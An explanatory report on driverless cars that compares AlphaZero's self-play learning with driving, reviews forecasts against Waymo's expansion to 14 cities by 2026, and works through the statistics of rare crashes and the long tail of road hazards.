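# Driverless cars, simulation and the long tail of rare road situations

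## Driverless cars, simulation and the claim they test

A driverless car drives itself, within stated limits, with no human on board responsible for the driving. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs such cars as taxis in the United States. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that the service covered 14 cities in September 2026. Developers train and test the driving software both on real roads and in simulation, where the software steers a virtual car through a computer model of a road. Each mile the virtual car covers is a simulated mile, though the contents of the model vary a good deal between simulators.

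Driverless cars have drawn attention well beyond the motor industry because they bear on a general claim about artificial intelligence, that once a program can practise a task in simulation, computing power will quickly make it better than the best humans. The best-known evidence for this claim comes from board games. Driving looks like evidence against it, since developers had simulators and plenty of computing power for years before the public could hail a driverless car.

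### What the car has to do

Engineers usually divide driving into perceiving, predicting, planning and controlling. Waymo (2021) gives an example from downtown San Francisco in which a cyclist riding against the traffic cuts in front of the car. The software perceives the cyclist by combining signals from cameras, radar, microphones and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), the sensors Waymo (2024) lists for its own cars. It uses these signals to identify the cyclist and work out their position and speed. It then predicts the paths the cyclist might take over the next few seconds and estimates how likely each one is. Next, it plans a path and a speed that keep the car clear of the likely ones without creating another danger, such as swerving into the next lane. Finally, it controls the steering and brakes to follow that plan. The software repeats this cycle many times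 a second because the cyclist may notice the car and change course. The cyclist's movements therefore depend partly on the car's, which matters a great deal for simulation.

The four jobs do not require four separate programs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model with a fast component that combines the sensor signals and a slower one, built on Google's Gemini model, that interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. Separate onboard software then checks the path.

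SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls the whole job of driving the "dynamic driving task". This includes signalling with lights, horn and gestures, but not choosing the destination.

### Assistance, driverless operation and the operational design domain

SAE International sorts cars into six levels of automation. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives or supervises the whole time, even if the car steers and brakes for itself. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, the system drives and handles its own failures within a limited domain. At Level 5, it would do so on any road a human could manage.

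A car that holds its lane on a motorway for an hour while its owner watches the road is still an assisted car. Driverless taxis are Level 4. If a computer or power supply fails, a Level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe stop, for instance by switching on its hazard lights and parking on the shoulder. It may still get remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere responds to its queries or suggests a route when the software's confidence is low, while the software keeps driving. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, avoids the everyday phrase "self-driving" because it blurs these differences.

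A Level 4 car is meant to drive itself only within its operational design domain, the set of places, roads, weather conditions and hours for which its developer has approved it. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that runs only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and a truck that shuttles by day between a sea port and a distribution centre 30 miles away. A developer can draw the domain to fit what the software can already do and widen it later. In one week of October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its robotaxi coverage across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

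### How AlphaZero learned chess and Go

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced in December 2017. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of each game and almost nothing else. It had no human games to study and was not told how much each piece was worth. It improved by self-play, in which a program learns by interacting with copies of itself.

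It is built around a neural network, a large formula with adjustable weights θ. The network takes a board position s and returns a list p of probabilities, one for each possible move, and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end. The weights start out random, so the play is effectively random at first.

Before each move, the program runs a search. It explores 800 lines of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried. The rules fix exactly which position each move leads to. The search produces a second list of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it rests on looking ahead. The program picks moves from π for both sides until the game is over, and the rules then give the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Finally, training adjusts the weights to shrink this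 quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises errors in the network's prediction of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. After the adjustment, the network alone plays a little more like the network and search combined. The next search starts from this better network and finds better moves, and the cycle repeats.

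With 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generating games, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or more than 1,300 games a second. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, and chess programs had been stronger than human champions for years. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a later, fuller evaluation in which the program played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. After about 13 days of training on Go, it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, the strongest Go program known at the time. The same design worked for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

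### What the recipe needed

Chess and Go are closed domains, meaning they have fixed, fully known rules that a computer can reproduce exactly. This gave AlphaZero five advantages, few of which apply to driving.

| Condition | Chess and Go | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | A short rulebook settles every legal move and its result | Traffic law covers part of the task; people break it, and nothing lays down a pedestrian's next step |
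| A perfect, cheap simulator | A program that applies the rules is the game itself | A model of a road is an approximation, and a closer one costs more computing |
| A clear score | Win, draw or loss | Safety, legality, comfort and progress, which can conflict |
| Harmless failure | A lost game costs nothing | A crash costs nothing in simulation and can kill on the road |
| An opponent that is a copy of the learner | The copy is a proper opponent and improves with the learner | The others on the road are people, who do not drive as the software does |

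The conditions depend on one another. Failure in a driving simulator is as harmless as failure at chess, but a simulated crash teaches the right lesson only if the real crash would have happened in the same way. The scoring problem is easier to work around. Waymo trains its software in simulation with rewards and penalties, and uses another learned model, called the Critic, to judge the quality of the driving. Somebody still had to decide what counts as good driving, whereas the rules of chess already defined success for AlphaZero.

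In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who has found perfect play against a copy of itself will do no worse against a different opponent. But much of driving is coordination with others. Two copies of the same software could settle on an order for crossing a four-way stop that works well between them and that no human driver expects.

None of this rules out machines learning to drive. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, DeepMind's leader Demis Hassabis (2024) gave a looser set of conditions. He said a problem suits this kind of AI if it has an enormous space of possible solutions, a clear objective, and lots of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both. DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold relied on data, starting from some 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Developers of driverless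 cars can also collect data, but they have to collect much of it on roads, at the speed of traffic.

### The question

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compare the two decades that driving took with AlphaZero's few hours. If simulation plus computing power yields superhuman skill, this difference needs explaining. Lack of practice is not an obvious explanation, since Waymo's *How simulation turns one flashing yellow light into thousands of hours* reports more than 2.5 billion simulated miles for 2016 alone. The claim about simulation may be wrong, or at least much too optimistic. Driving may also never have met the conditions under which anyone should have expected the claim to hold. Or the software may have become skilful sooner than the public service suggests, with the remaining years spent on something other than learning to drive.

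### The long tail

Much of the debate is about the "long tail", the many kinds of road situation that are each rare but together occur often across a large fleet. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be open, so a program that checks only for free space would drive past, when it would be more sensible to turn around or take another route. SAE International mentions two more ordinary cases. In one, a driverless car meets unannounced roadworks and cannot find a way around them. In the other, it stops for an object that seems too big to drive over, and a remote assistant looking through its cameras sees that the object is an empty bag.

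Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and each turns up once in 100 million miles. A car will then meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, and a fleet that drives a million miles a week will meet about 100 a week. But the fleet will meet any particular kind, such as the burning vehicle, only about once in two years, so it will get very little practice at each.

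Developers can shorten the tail of rare situations by narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are designed to drive. For example, they can keep the cars out of snow or off motorways, but a fire could happen in any domain they choose.

In one sense, chess has a far longer tail of rare situations than driving. *Learning to Play* gives the number of possible chess positions as about 10^47, and AlphaZero's training updates drew on fewer than three billion. Nearly every position it could meet in a serious game was new to it. That did little harm, because the new positions followed the rules it had practised with, and because its simulator could reach any position without a programmer having thought of it first. A driving simulator has neither advantage. A person or another model has to add the burning vehicle and get right how the smoke looks and what the surrounding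 drivers do. The number of strange situations is therefore a smaller obstacle than the lack of an exact procedure for producing them.

### Skill, proof and deployment

Arguments about driving and simulation often confuse three things that can arrive years apart. Driving skill is how well the software drives within its domain. Proof of safety is the evidence that gives a developer, a regulator or the public confidence in that skill. Deployment at scale means enough cars in enough places for ordinary people to use them. The claim about simulation concerns skill, but the dates people cite against it are mostly deployment dates. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related distinction between AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and their adoption, each of which moves at its own speed.

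For AlphaZero, the three were hardly separate. Its makers could prove its strength with a match of 1,000 games, and it needed no permission to play.

Proof is harder to obtain for a car. The first international regulation for driverless systems, which a United Nations forum adopted on June 24, 2026, requires them to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must support this with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. They assemble the evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a safety case identifies the hazards, shows how the maker has reduced them and shows that the testing was sufficient for the system's intended use. Manufacturers must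 also monitor the cars in service and report safety problems to the authorities. A car could meet the human standard well before its maker could demonstrate it. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) found no consensus among manufacturers on design standards, which makes it difficult to assess all the systems in the same way.

Deployment has obstacles of its own. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that development costs and safety concerns have long slowed progress, and that manufacturers feared one country's rules would shut out cars developed for another. Even where the cars run, access tends to come in stages. Waymo carried some riders in San Diego and Tampa for part of 2026 and gradually admitted others from September. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that the service was open to anyone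 with its app on October 14. A city may lack driverless taxis because the software cannot handle its winters, because nobody has yet shown that it can, or because the company has sent its cars somewhere else first.

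## What was forecast and when driverless service arrived

How late driverless cars were depends on what people had promised. Some forecasts were about rides open to the public, some about cars people could buy, and some about cars that could drive anywhere. Press reports often conflated the three.

### Google's forecasts

On September 25, 2012, California's governor signed a law at Google's headquarters on testing driverless cars on public roads. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin spoke at the event, and reports of his forecast differ. Mountain View Voice (2012) quoted him as saying that people could "count on one hand the number of years" before they would be "able to experience this". He expected a broad group of Google employees to test the cars within a year and the general public to get the technology "several years after that". The Associated Press's *California governor signs driverless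 cars bill* (Chea, 2012) reported that Brin expected the cars to be commercially available within a decade. A month later, Nextgov's *Google's biggest innovation, according to Google, is its robot cars* (2012) gave the forecast as "robot-cars for everyone within the next five years". Neither earlier report has Brin promising a car for everyone by 2017. Brin also said that the fleet had managed only about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention by a human, which he said was not good enough.

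Google kept to the first part of Brin's schedule. In a March 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, Chris Urmson, who then led the project, said that 100 employees had used the cars in their daily lives in 2013, though they had to keep paying attention to the road. He also said that Google was testing its software on three million simulated miles a day, which he offered as a measure of how much experience the cars had. The cars drove about 10,000 real miles a week, according to Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015).

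Urmson ended the talk with the best-known forecast of the period. He said it was "hard to say" when the cars would arrive, then pointed out that his elder son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and added, "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen." This was a goal, but it was soon treated as a date. By October, according to Fortune (2015), Urmson was indicating about four years when asked when people could buy such a car. Most car executives had predicted a decade or more. Google was vaguer about the product. According to its July interview with Urmson, the company was still working out how to bring the technology to market, and sharing cars might suit it better than owning them.

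In March 2016, Urmson told an audience in Austin that some people expected driverless cars in three years and others in thirty, and that the truth was "a bit of both", according to The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016). Fox Business' *Everything We Learned About Google's Self-Driving Car at SXSW* reports that only some people would get the cars in three years, and that the first were likely to go where the weather was good and the roads were easy. By June 2019, Urmson was running Aurora, a company that makes driving software. He then expected "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles" within five years and driverless cars everywhere in 30 to 50 years, according to a Slate interview relayed in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*

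### Musk, the car industry and a sceptic

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made bolder claims and kept renewing them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes a list of them, compiled by the journalist Victor Luckerson, in his May 2019 post *AGI Has Been Delayed*. In 2015 Musk predicted "complete autonomy" by 2017, with regulatory approval a year later. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017. In 2017 he said people would be able to sleep safely in their Teslas in about two years. In April 2019 he told investors that the following year Tesla would have a million cars on the road that were so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention".

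Brooks replied with a forecast that there would be no driverless Tesla taxis on December 31, 2020. To count, a taxi had to operate without a safety driver, take paying members of the public where they chose, and use regular streets among human drivers. He was right, as Tesla did not start a taxi service until 2025.

Musk was not alone. Brooks has long shown readers a chart of 20 forecasts that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026) found in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none had come true by its due date or since. He chose the forecasts and judges them strictly, but zero out of 18 leaves little doubt that the industry's public promises were far too optimistic.

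Brooks had published dated forecasts on January 1, 2018, when many readers thought he was very pessimistic. He expected driverless taxis in ten major American cities no earlier than 2025, and in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. He expected driverless taxis that pick people up and drop them off wherever they like, even within a limited area, no earlier than 2032. "No earlier than" forecasts are fairly safe, because only unexpectedly fast progress can prove them wrong.

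### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in 10 American cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, since almost everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. Some were stricter and required the service to be able to handle more than half of the commutes in each city, after allowing for bad weather and for trips that began or ended outside its area. In April 2016 he put the chance of ten cities, without the commuting requirement, at 60%. By 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%.

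Christiano lost, because in July 2023 Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified, and Waymo was still preparing to open in San Francisco. He then made a new forecast. His median date for ten of the 50 largest American cities to qualify, meaning the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late, was about two and a half years away, or early 2026. For the version with the commuting condition, it was three and a half years away. He had first written two years and two and a half years, but changed both within a minute of posting, which he said showed how rough they were.

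Waymo began service in its tenth city between January and the end of August 2026. It had five cities at the start of the year, by Brooks's count. Launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on September 1 brought it to 14, according to Compton, so it must have had 11 before then. A Bloomberg fleet breakdown, relayed in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), lists 11 cities besides the September launches: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Nashville, Dallas, Orlando, Houston and San Antonio. Ten remain without Orlando, which is not one of the 50 largest cities. The date would be later if a city counted only once anyone could ride, because San Antonio did not open to everyone until October 14.

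The 2016 forecast was two and a half to just over three years too early, while the 2023 median was off by about seven months at most. The harder version is not due until early 2027, but Waymo would have to grow very quickly to meet it. In September its service areas in Dallas and Houston were each about 50 square miles, a small part of either city.

The headlines came from the people most willing to name an early date, but the bets also give some evidence of what others in the field believed. Christiano remembers that most experts and technology workers he talked to thought 50% was too high, and that the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. This is weak evidence about the whole industry, because the sample was small, he was recalling it seven years later, and anyone willing to bet against him was bound to be a doubter. Still, it fits with Fortune's report that most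 car executives expected to wait a decade or more, and with Urmson's hesitation before he mentioned his son.

### From Phoenix to 14 cities

In May 2019, Waymo's trial in Phoenix was open to 400 pre-approved people. By 2022, the service there was open enough that Christiano thought it might count towards his bets.

San Francisco came next, where Cruise, owned by General Motors, led at first. Brooks credits Cruise with the first regular service in a major American city's downtown, although in 2023 many of its riders could use it only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. and in half of the city. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street that October. It closed the business in December 2024.

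That left Waymo well ahead. At the start of 2025 it was carrying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and during the year it added Austin and Atlanta, where riders book through Uber. It had 1,500 cars in May 2025. It promised five more cities for 2026 (Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando), and by September of that year it had opened in all of them and in four others. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counted 15 metropolitan areas in October. Such counts vary by about one, depending on how the counter draws the boundaries.

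Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) also gives a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in little more than two months.

The best recent figures on rides come from California, where Waymo has to report them to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier. The summer was weaker, perhaps partly because Waymo kept its cars off freeways from May until the end of July, and third-quarter rides were 3% below the second quarter's.

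Waymo was adding 50 million driverless miles a quarter across all its cities, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). California accounted for 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, about two thirds of that. But the car had no passenger on nearly half of the California miles, so mileage overstates how much people used the service.

Waymo's two best-known American rivals are much further behind. Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. Reports in December 2025 described some Teslas driving around Austin with nobody on board, but paying customers still rode with a monitor. According to Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, all of Tesla's taxis in the summer of 2026 had a human driver either inside or following right behind in another car. The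 service has still spread, and Lambert reported that its area in Houston was about 250 square miles by late October.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs a small service with no driver on board, using vehicles that have no steering wheel or pedals. At the start of 2026 it was giving free rides in limited parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied. It has since enlarged its San Francisco area, but in the summer Brooks still described the service as not really available to the public.

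### How late the cars were

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: people can "experience this" within a handful of years | 2017 | Public rides in Phoenix by 2022 | Up to 5 years |
| Brin, 2012: commercially available within a decade | 2022 | Available as a taxi ride | Roughly on time |
| Urmson, 2015: a car to buy in about four years | 2019 | Still only taxis at the start of 2026 | Over 6 years so far |
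| Urmson, 2016: as few as three years, for some people | 2019 | Public rides in Phoenix by 2022 | Up to 3 years |
| Christiano, 2016: ten American cities | July 2023 | Tenth city between January and August 2026 | 2.5 to 3 years |
| Brooks, 2018: ten cities no earlier than 2025 | 2025 or later | The same | None; forecast correct |
| Musk, 2019: a million Teslas that nobody needs to watch | 2020 | Tesla's taxis still had a human aboard or close behind in mid-2026 | Over 5 years so far |
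| Urmson, 2019: a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles | 2024 | Waymo had 1,500 in May 2025 | Roughly on time |

The table counts a taxi as driverless even when remote assistance staff sometimes help it. In 2018 Brooks had meant a car that needed no human help at all, and none of these services meets that standard. In January 2026 he wrote that the companies do not advertise how often their staff step in, and that people believed it was every few miles. The California data suggest that it is much rarer. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote team helped cars at 161,824 stops in the third quarter, or about one every 200 miles and four for every 100 rides. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since a count of stops could leave out advice to a moving car.

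In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed his definition and agreed to count services like Waymo's when judging his forecast about 50 cities. That forecast still looks likely to hold, because Waymo would have to more than triple the number of cities it serves by the end of 2027 to prove it wrong. But under the looser definition, another forecast by Brooks, the field's best-known sceptic, was at least seven years too pessimistic. He did not expect a taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032, and Waymo was already offering something very like that in San Francisco by the start of 2025.

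A taxi service in a few cities would not have fulfilled Urmson's promise about his son, because a teenager can do without a licence only where driverless cars go everywhere the family car does. His son reached licence age around the end of 2019. In most of the United States, a 16-year-old who wants to get around by car without a parent still has to learn to drive. Urmson's 2019 estimate implies that driverless cars will be everywhere some time between 2049 and 2069.

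## How rare serious events are and what that does to testing

Some of the delay arises because fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a developer needs an enormous amount of driving to show that its cars are safer than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used 2013 as their benchmark, when crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would take about 9,000 years to cover the average distance per death.

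The rate has not changed much since. It was 1.10 in 2025 (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, 2026) and 1.02 in the first half of 2026 (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*).

### How far a car must go without killing anyone

Suppose a developer's cars have never killed anyone, and the developer wants to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of covering n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a very small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). The clean record becomes convincing once a car as deadly as a human driver would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

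n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

The 2.996 is also the number of deaths to expect if people drove the same distance. The driverless cars therefore have to cover a distance that would normally involve about three deaths without having any.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover this distance. In 2016 that seemed hopeless, because Google had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. At Waymo's recent pace of 50 million driverless miles a quarter, covering the distance takes less than a year and a half.

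But 275 million miles is a minimum, and even a very safe car could fail the test. A car with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, and a car with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. A test that allows for one death has to run for about 435 million miles.

### Why small improvements take billions of miles

A record with no deaths shows only that the death rate is probably below some limit. To estimate the rate itself, the developer has to count deaths, and a count of rare events typically varies by chance by about its square root. A fleet that averages 100 deaths over some distance will often record 90 or 110. An estimate within 20% either way at 95% confidence requires a count x where 1.96/√x = 0.2, which gives 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many deaths, and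 a safer car would need more miles to reach the same count.

Showing an improvement over human drivers is harder still if the improvement is modest. With h for the human death rate and c for the car's, Kalra and Paddock use this formula:

n = c × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (h − c)²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the required distance is 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842 it would be 5 billion, but the test would then have only an even chance of detecting a real 20% improvement. For a 5% improvement, the required distance is 215 billion miles. The gap h − c is then a quarter of the size, and because the formula squares it, the distance grows about sixteenfold, plus a little more because c is higher.

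| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, after a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

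Waymo's present fleet would need more than 50 years to drive the 11 billion miles that would reveal a 20% improvement in the death rate. It would need less than ten months to drive the 161 million miles that would reveal the same improvement in injuries, so good evidence about injuries can arrive decades before good evidence about deaths. A large improvement also takes far fewer miles to show than a small one. By the same formula, showing that a car halves the death rate would take about 1.1 billion miles, or less than six years at Waymo's pace.

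The formula treats the car and the human benchmark as fixed, but both change. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, pointed out in a mailing-list post (Koopman, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) that every software update may invalidate the earlier miles, and so may every change in the roads where the cars operate. A developer that updates its software every few weeks will never drive 275 million miles with one version. It can still argue that each version is at least as good as the last, but it needs separate evidence for that. Koopman added that human crash rates vary so much with conditions that a company can pick a flattering one for comparison. The benchmark also changes over time. In 1994 the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

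Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation as one of several supplements to road testing. But the arithmetic above applies only if hazards occur in the test as often as they do in traffic, and simulation "only tests things you have thought of" (Koopman 2018, *Software Risk and Autonomy*).

### Nines of reliability

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A success rate of 99.9% is three nines, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. In 2022 Alyssa Vance, in *Humans are very reliable agents*, used this scale to explain why driverless cars had lagged so far behind language and image software. Vance assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions a mile. At one death per 100 million miles, that is one fatal error in ten billion decisions, or ten nines. (The percentage in the post mistakenly has eleven.) Some text generators from the safety group Redwood Research were among the most reliable machine-learning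 systems Vance could point to. They reached about 99.997%, which means they failed roughly 300,000 times as often as drivers make fatal errors.

Vance suggests that each extra nine typically takes about the same amount of engineering work. If so, software that gets 99.9% of its decisions right is three tenths of the way to ten nines. It would make a mistake every ten miles, so a short demonstration ride could easily go without one. This may be partly why people with impressive prototypes named such early dates. But the rule about effort is only a rule of thumb, and Vance offers no measurements to support it.

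A reader commenting on the post raised a more basic objection to the ten nines. Drivers make many small decisions, and a later one can usually correct a bad one, so they do not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile. Suppose a driver lets the car drift once in 10,000 decisions, and then has three chances to notice, with a 1% probability of missing each. If the misses are independent, a drift leads to a crash once in ten billion decisions. The driver reaches ten nines overall, although no single decision is better than four nines.

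In practice, the misses are not independent. A drowsy driver may miss all three chances for the same reason, and software that has mistaken one object for another will probably make the same mistake a tenth of a second later. Correction therefore works well against random slips but badly against a persistent misunderstanding. The number of nines also depends on what counts as a decision. One decision a mile gives eight nines, and 10,000 a mile gives twelve. Another reader gave some of the credit to the engineers who made roads and cars more forgiving, and much of their work helps driverless cars too. The death rate per mile is the firm figure, and the nines are a rough indication of how far ordinary machine-learning accuracy falls short of the reliability that rate implies.

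### Why rare events teach so little

Rarity also makes learning harder. For each weight in a neural network, the training program calculates how strongly each example pushes the weight up or down, then averages the pushes over a batch. These averages estimate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights.

In a simplified example, a million short clips of driving include only one near miss. Each ordinary clip pushes a certain weight up or down by 1 at random, and the near miss pushes it up by 1. The ordinary pushes mostly cancel out, but their sum will typically be around 1,000 in one direction or the other, because random sums grow with the square root of the number of terms. The useful push of 1 is lost in this noise. More data of the same kind helps only slowly, and it would take about a trillion clips for the near misses to add up to as much as the noise. If the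 developer discarded the ordinary clips, only the push from the near miss would remain.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, prove a general version of this. Let Y be the push from a randomly chosen example, μ its average, and ρ the share of examples that are safety-critical. Assume that the ordinary pushes average zero. The developer can then average all the pushes, or first replace the ordinary ones with zero. Both methods give μ on average, but their variances per example, which measure the noise, differ:

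- With all the pushes: E[Y²] − μ²
- With only the safety-critical pushes: ρE[Y²] − μ²

The second expression assumes that safety-critical pushes are typically about as large as ordinary ones. Dividing it by ρ gives E[Y²] − μ²/ρ, which cannot exceed the first expression because ρ is less than 1. The variance with all the data is therefore at least 1/ρ times as large. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) gave one in a million as an example of ρ, and at that value the variance is at least a million times as large.

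The assumptions are convenient but do not fit every stage of training. At the start, when the weights are random, safety-critical and ordinary examples may well change them by about the same amount. Later, the network has usually learned to handle ordinary driving, so ordinary examples change the weights less and surprising ones have a relatively larger effect. Early training on ordinary roads also teaches steering and braking, which matter in an emergency. Liu and Feng say that the assumptions simplify the theory and need not hold strictly in practice. The factor of a million is better taken as a warning about the scale of the problem than as a measurement of how much slower real training is.

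The same difficulty affects the software that recognises objects. According to Liu and Feng, standard methods for handling imbalanced data can cope when common classes are up to about 1,000 times as frequent as rare ones, but in safety-critical driving the ratio often exceeds a million. Copying human drivers does not help much either, because dangerous interactions are "vanishingly rare in human driving logs" (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, 2026). The problem gets worse as cars improve, because better cars produce fewer failures to learn from.

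The theorem also suggests training mostly on rare events as a remedy, for instance with simulators that produce them far more often than real roads do. The software needs training on near misses as well as crashes. Picking out the right moments is hard, because much of a crash recording may show normal driving.

Another possibility is to build software that needs fewer examples. People typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours, as Liu and Feng note, and most of them have never practised avoiding a burning lorry. They manage because they already know about fire, lorries and other people. Rarity is a problem mainly for software that has to learn each danger from examples of it, and large models trained on text and images may partly avoid this problem.

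### What remains after the common hazards are fixed

Even if the software could learn perfectly from a single example, the developer would still have to find one. Koopman illustrates this with two imaginary worlds, in both of which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each turns up once every 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing will reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck the developer can fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each turns up once every 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing will reveal only about 1% of them. After the developer has fixed every problem it found, the car will go 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

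Real hazards are unlikely to be equally common. With 1,000 kinds of hazard and again one dangerous encounter per million miles in total, equal frequencies can be compared with a power law in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Under the power law, the most common kind occurs once every 7.5 million miles and the rarest once every 7.5 billion. The table shows how much of the risk remains as the developer fixes hazards, starting with the most common, if every hazard is equally harmful and every fix works.

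| Kinds fixed, commonest first | Risk left, equal frequencies | Risk left, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 61% |
| 100 | 90% | 31% |
| 500 | 50% | 9% |
| 900 | 10% | 1.4% |

With the power law, the first ten fixes remove 39% of the risk, so a developer who extrapolated from them would underestimate the work left. To go from one dangerous encounter per million miles to one per 100 million, the developer has to fix about 930 of the 1,000 kinds.

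The developer also has to find the hazards. Suppose it fixes each kind the first time one of its cars meets it. After a billion miles, about 37% of the risk will remain if all kinds are equally frequent, and 21% if their frequencies follow the power law. After ten billion miles, less than 0.01% will remain with equal frequencies, but 1.7% with the power law. The problem is worse if there are more kinds of hazard. If the power law extends to a million kinds, fixing the 1,000 most common leaves 48% of the risk. For this reason, Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a developer might never reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it.

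Liu and Feng argue that the real problem is the rarity of dangerous situations and that the shape of the distribution is not essential. They are right about the noise in training, because a single near miss among a million clips would be just as hard to learn from if all near misses were alike. But the shape does affect how much a fix improves safety. Dangerous surprises are equally rare in Koopman's two worlds, yet a fix helps more in one than in the other.

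Nobody knows how many kinds of hazard there are, and the number depends on how one counts. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, stresses that many hazards are new combinations of familiar things. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then go when the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. If each combination counts as a separate kind of hazard, the list is practically endless.

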